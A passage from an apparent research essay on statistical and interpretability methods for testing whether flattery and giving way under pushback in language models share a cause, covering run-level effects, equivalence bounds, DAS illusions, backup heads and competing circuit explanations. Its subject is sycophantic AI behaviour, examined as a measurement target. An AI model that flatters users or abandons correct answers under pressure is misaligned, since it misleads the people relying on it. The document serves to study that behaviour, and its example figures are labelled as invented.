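Suppose the researcher asks each copy 200 questions and samples ten answers to each, which gives 2,000 answers. Ten answers to one question tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than answers to ten different questions. If m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question, n answers are worth about

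n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 2,000 answers are worth 2,000 / 5.5, or about 364.

Training runs need the same treatment, because the claim is about what a kind of training does, not about one copy. More answers from a copy give a more precise estimate for that copy, but they don't show whether another run would turn out the same way. The researcher should calculate one effect for each run and compare the runs.

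The table gives invented results for three base models, one more than the design requires. Each number is the rate of giving way after removing a matched control minus the rate after removing the candidate subspace, in percentage points.

| Base model | Effect in each of five runs | Mean | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 14, 9, 17, 6, 14 | 12 | 7.8 to 16.2 |
| Y | 3, −2, 1, 4, −1 | 1 | −1.4 to 3.4 |
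| Z | 10, −6, 3, −4, 2 | 1 | −5.0 to 7.0 |

The interval is the mean ± 2.13 × s / √5, where s is the standard deviation of the five effects and 2.13 is the t-distribution value for five runs. In model X, the subspace clearly contributes to giving way. Models Y and Z have the same mean effect, and neither effect differs significantly from zero, but only Y's results are good evidence that the effect is small.

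To claim that removal has no effect, the researcher needs an equivalence bound, which is the largest effect that would still count as negligible. Suppose training raised the rate of giving way from 20 to 50 per cent. The researcher might decide in advance that a component responsible for less than a sixth of that rise, or 5 percentage points, can't explain why the traits go together. The effect of removal then counts as negligible if its whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −5 and 5. This is the same as running two tests at the 5 per cent level, one against each bound. Model Y passes, but the result for model Z is inconclusive. If the mean and spread stayed the same, Z would need nine runs to pass.

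Treating each answer as independent would hide this difference. The five runs provide 10,000 answers with the candidate removed and 10,000 with the control removed. If about 40 per cent of them give way, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 10,000), or 0.7 points. The interval for Z would then be about −0.1 to 2.1, which looks like a firm null result even though the runs ranged from −6 to 10.

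A single mixed-effects model can account for how much the effect of removal varies between questions and between runs. Boguraev and colleagues used one to test whether grammatical similarity predicts transfer, with separate terms for variation between language models, training languages and test languages. Two or three base models are too few to estimate how much language models vary in general, so the researcher should report results for each base model separately.

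Interpreting a null result also requires showing that the intervention worked. If removing the subspace doesn't reduce flattery in the flattery-trained copies, then its failure to reduce giving way elsewhere isn't evidence against a shared cause.

### Five claims of increasing strength

"These traits share a cause" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would defeat it |
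|---|---|---|
| The traits are correlated | Models that flatter more also give way more | The correlation disappears when each model family counts once |
| They are coupled in training | Training on flattery changes giving way | Neutral training in the same format changes it as much |
| They are coupled under internal intervention | Adding or removing a flattery direction changes giving way while the weights stay fixed | A matched control changes it as much |
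| They depend on one component | Removing it lowers both traits and spares unrelated ones | Giving way no longer falls when flattery is held fixed |
| They depend on it across training histories | A component found through either trait controls the other in copies never trained on the first, and the result recurs across runs and base models | Removing the component leaves the other trait within the equivalence bound in those copies |

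Refuting a claim at one level doesn't always refute the claims at other levels. Two traits can depend on one component even if training a model on flattery doesn't change how readily it gives way. If the component links the traits in one base model but not in another, the fourth claim still holds for the first.

The fourth claim is the weakest that asserts a shared mechanism. A developer would need the fifth before relying on the shared mechanism in a newly trained model.

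### A direction the model doesn't normally use

Even an intervention that changes both traits can mislead if it works by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number never affects the output and the second is always zero, so the output is always x and depends only on the third.

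Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher swaps in activations from an input of 5, but only along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The swap produces this output without changing the third number, the only one that normally carries the signal. Instead, the difference in the first number between the two inputs changes the second number, which raises the output.

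Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model had to name the person receiving something, such as Mary in a sentence where she and John go shopping and John hands over some milk. Swapping all the activations inside one layer's feed-forward block strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8 per cent. Swapping a single learned direction in the same block weakened the preference by 46.7 per cent. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers, the swap weakened the preference by only 13.5 per cent.

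Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this last check also rejects sound directions. In the small network, the third hidden number is the obvious place to intervene, yet removing the part of that direction that can't affect the output reduces the swap's result from 5 to 1.8. They also point out that the learned direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer to the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift in preference of this size still matters, because a few such components together could change the answer.

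The objection to the check is right, but it doesn't explain the gap between −8 and 46.7 per cent. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how such gaps arise. When a researcher splits a layer's activations into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part approximately add up to the effect of swapping everything. If the full swap moves the output by 1 and swapping one direction moves it by 3, swapping the rest must move it by about −2. A method that rewards larger effects therefore tends to select directions whose effects the rest of the layer normally offsets.

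DAS usually rewards larger effects in this way. On movie reviews in a small Qwen model, its direction moved the output about three times as far as swapping the model's entire final state did. Across 14 models, most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the full swap instead of making the new answer as likely as possible. They recommend reporting a learned direction's effect next to that of a full swap at the same place, and also trying the full swap in combination with another part of the sentence. If the full swap does nothing, the direction's effect isn't evidence that the model uses that place.

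Boguraev and colleagues used the version of DAS that rewards larger effects, so their figures may overstate how much the models rely on these directions. That bias wouldn't easily explain why transfer follows grammatical similarity. DAS may also overfit. Kumon and Yanaka found that DAS directions failed on sentences with new vocabulary and templates, while simply replacing activations gave consistent results. Boguraev and colleagues did test new answer words for two constructions, and transfer mostly held up.

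In the flattery study, the researcher can reduce the risk by building the subspace from differences in average activations instead of training it for maximum effect. Step 6 should also include a swap of the whole layer. If swapping the whole layer reduces how often the model gives way by 18 points and swapping only the subspace reduces it by 15, the subspace may account for most of the layer's effect. If swapping only the subspace reduces it by 30 points, at least some of that reduction comes from swapping the subspace without the rest of the layer.

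### When other components compensate

Removing a component can also make it look less important than it is, because other components may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same tendency in many later layers of several models, although the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

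Gong and colleagues give an example from the same name-completion task, in which three heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. Removing these heads lowers the model's preference for that name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each remaining head, once with the main heads present and once with them gone. Removing a backup does much more damage in the second case. Using this increase to identify the backups gave an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

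If removing the flattery subspace leaves giving way unchanged, the researcher can search for backups in the same way and remove them too. But removing enough of the model will weaken almost any trait. The researcher should therefore repeat the search and removal after removing each matched control, and count a drop in giving way as evidence of a shared cause only if it is larger than the drops in the control runs.

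Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups switch on at all. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the verdict, and many later components pushed against them even in the intact model. When the main neurons' signal weakens, this opposition weakens too, which looks like repair. They describe a later component's contribution to the correct verdict as

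E = c + γλ,

where λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite verdict. The constant c is the contribution when λ is 0, and a negative γ means that the component opposes the signal. If c is 1 and γ is −2, for example, the component contributes −1 normally, 1 with no signal and 3 when the signal is reversed.

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 components, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the components from the weights before running any intervention. They fitted the lines at three values of λ, and the lines predicted the results at two values in between fairly well.

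This account doesn't rule out backups that are completely inactive until something fails, but it is a reason to test several strengths. Setting a component to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt can correspond to different values of λ, so two researchers who each remove "the same component" may get different results. In the flattery study, the researcher could set the subspace to its values from neutral copies, then to points halfway between those and its normal values. A steady response would be easier to trust than a change at a single setting.

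### Several explanations for one model

Even if every intervention were perfect, more than one explanation could still fit the results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test a very large number of possible explanations. They found 85 different parts of the network that performed the task perfectly on their own. Each part could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's activations, all of which passed every swap test perfectly.

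Most of these explanations contradict each other. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on up to four tasks reduced the number, which may offer some hope for language models, since they use the same weights for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not extend to large models, but argue that someone would have to show why it disappears.

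One adequate account of flattery might include a component that also produces giving way, while another equally adequate account leaves it out. Whether the circuits found for the two traits overlap is therefore weak evidence about whether they share a mechanism. The proposed study depends less on choosing between such accounts, because the researcher changes one specified component and measures what happens to both traits.

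A developer who wants to reduce both traits may only need to know that one component affects both. The claim that the model flatters and gives way because it represents what the user wants to hear needs more evidence, since another explanation of the same component might fit the results equally well, such as a general reluctance to write anything negative. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need cases where they lead to different predictions. For example, if a user asks for harsh criticism, a component that tracks the user's wishes should make the model more critical, while a reluctance to be negative should make it less critical.
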